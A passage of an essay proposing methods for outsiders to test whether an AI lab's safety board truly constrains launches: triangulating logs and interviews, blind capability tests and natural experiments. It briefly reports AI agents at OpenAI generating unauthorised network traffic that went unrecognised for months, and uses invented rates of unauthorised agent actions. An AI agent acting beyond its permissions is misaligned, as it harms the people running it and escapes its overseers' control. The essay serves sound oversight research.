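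Newspaper reports based on several unnamed people are harder to weigh. Readers see the journalist's conclusion but not whether the journalist allowed for some sources having heard the story from others. Pilditch and colleagues show that the usual Bayesian models cannot calculate how much to discount the sources for this, so someone has to supply the discount from outside the model. A journalist who explains how each source knows a fact therefore gives readers information they cannot work out themselves.

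The log is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the lab may have chosen which logs to hand over, making it easier for a symbolic board to supply one impressive delay. Raising the probability that a symbolic board could supply one from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the results from 0.59 to 0.33 and from 0.79 to 0.56. This probability depends on the kind of symbolic board being considered, since one delayed launch is almost impossible for a board that never meets but quite possible for one that executives allow to hold up only minor products. Fairfield and Charman therefore recommend comparing specific rival explanations instead of asking whether a single hypothesis is true or false.

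They also admit that putting numbers on qualitative evidence is quite arbitrary. They measure the strength of evidence in decibels, as with sound, and suggest that evidence decisively favours one explanation at about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1. The invented log is worth about 8 decibels and a critical account about 2 in the other direction, so the evidence in the example is far from decisive. The numbers are most useful when two people disagree. If one thinks the board works and the other thinks it is a sham, writing down their figures may show that they agree about the former employees and differ only about who selected the log.

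### A feasible study of one lab

The Boeing panel shows how much one company can reveal to outsiders. Congress ordered the review in a 2020 law, and the panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024. It read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, used seven surveys, conducted over 250 interviews and met employees at six sites. The documents alone would have given a much better impression of Boeing than all the evidence together did. Boeing's written safety procedures matched the international and American frameworks, but they were complex, kept changing and confused employees. The panel also found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company over safety culture.

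A university team at an AI lab would have fewer people and no such law to support it, but it could still learn a lot from a sample of past decisions.

The team and the lab would first sign publication terms that limit what the lab may remove and let the team report which records the lab refused to provide. The team would also write down in advance what it expected to find if the board was substantive and if it was not, and which way each source was likely to err. Without a written prediction, a team that had come to like the lab could count almost any result as evidence that the board was substantive. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* describes triangulation as mainly prospective, because researchers choose complementary approaches before they begin.

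The team would then draw its sample from the system that records when each model version became available to staff or customers. It should not use the board's minutes, because they leave out decisions nobody brought to the board. It should also look beyond releases. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

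A reasonable sample would be 30 decisions chosen at random from the previous 18 months. If the lab had bypassed its board in one decision out of ten, this sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one bypass. The team could add ten decisions in which a test result fell close to a threshold or arrived in the last week before a launch. It should report these separately, because they show what happens under pressure but not how often it happens. Using past decisions also means that nobody was performing for the researchers when they made them.

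For each decision, the team would use logs to establish when the test finished, when the board saw the result, when somebody approved the launch and when the model was released. Two researchers would judge from these times alone whether the result could have affected the decision. Two others, who had not seen the logs, would interview the person who had raised a concern and the person who had wanted to go ahead. They would ask both how they knew what they described, which would show whether their accounts came from the same meeting. Interviewing everyone involved in the sampled decisions would make it harder for managers to work out who had criticised them.

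The team would then compare the two sets of judgements. If the logs and interviews both indicated that a result had changed a launch, the finding would be fairly secure. The team could ask specific follow-up questions where the two conflicted. For instance, a log might show that approval came three hours after a bad result, while both interviewees remembered a week of argument. Perhaps the argument took place in a chat that the lab had deleted, or concerned another model.

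The study would count, for example, how many of the thirty decisions changed after a challenge, and would describe the decisions in which the board was bypassed or overruled. It would not show what happens at other labs, and a lab that agrees to these terms is probably more confident in its practices than one that refuses.

### What would show that the practice lowers risk?

A lab could do well on every part of this study without being any safer if its board relied on a test that does not detect the danger. Interviews about who can stop a launch will not reveal this means–ends decoupling, however many are done. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that labs publish how long they take to build each model and how long independent reviewers take to check it. They accept that their proposal has the same limit, because how long a review takes does not show how good it is.

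A different kind of evidence is needed to find out whether the test detects the danger. Outside experts could give the lab's testers several models, including one that the experts know can break into a defended network, without saying which one it is. If the testers clear that model, the board's authority is of little use. Independent attackers could also try to defeat the lab's safeguards before and after a review, to see whether the repairs required by the review made attacks harder.

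Such before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because a lab may improve for other reasons. Two of the designs that Lawlor and colleagues describe would help. One is a natural experiment, in which a change reaches some groups before others for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab introduces a safety review for its coding agents in March but for its research agents only in October, because the reviewer was on leave. By September, unauthorised actions per thousand runs have fallen from 8 to 3 among the coding agents and from 8 to 7 among the research agents. The research agents had not yet had the review, so their drop of one must have another cause, and the review might account for four of the coding agents' drop of five.

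The other design uses a negative control, an outcome the review should not affect. If the coding agents also began to crash much less often, although the review did not cover crashes, their engineers had probably become more careful in general. In that case, the researcher should attribute less of the fall in unauthorised actions to the review.

The time between a warning sign and somebody understanding it is another useful measure. At OpenAI, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. If a new monitoring practice cut that delay from about two months to two days in later incidents, the lab would have more time to stop an attack. A researcher would have to check that the later incidents were not simply easier to recognise.

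All of these measures concern intrusions, failed safeguards and slow responses, which happen often enough to be counted. A lower rate of these failures means a lower chance of catastrophe only if the two have the same causes, and they may not. Injury rates at BP's refineries were falling before the explosion at Texas City.
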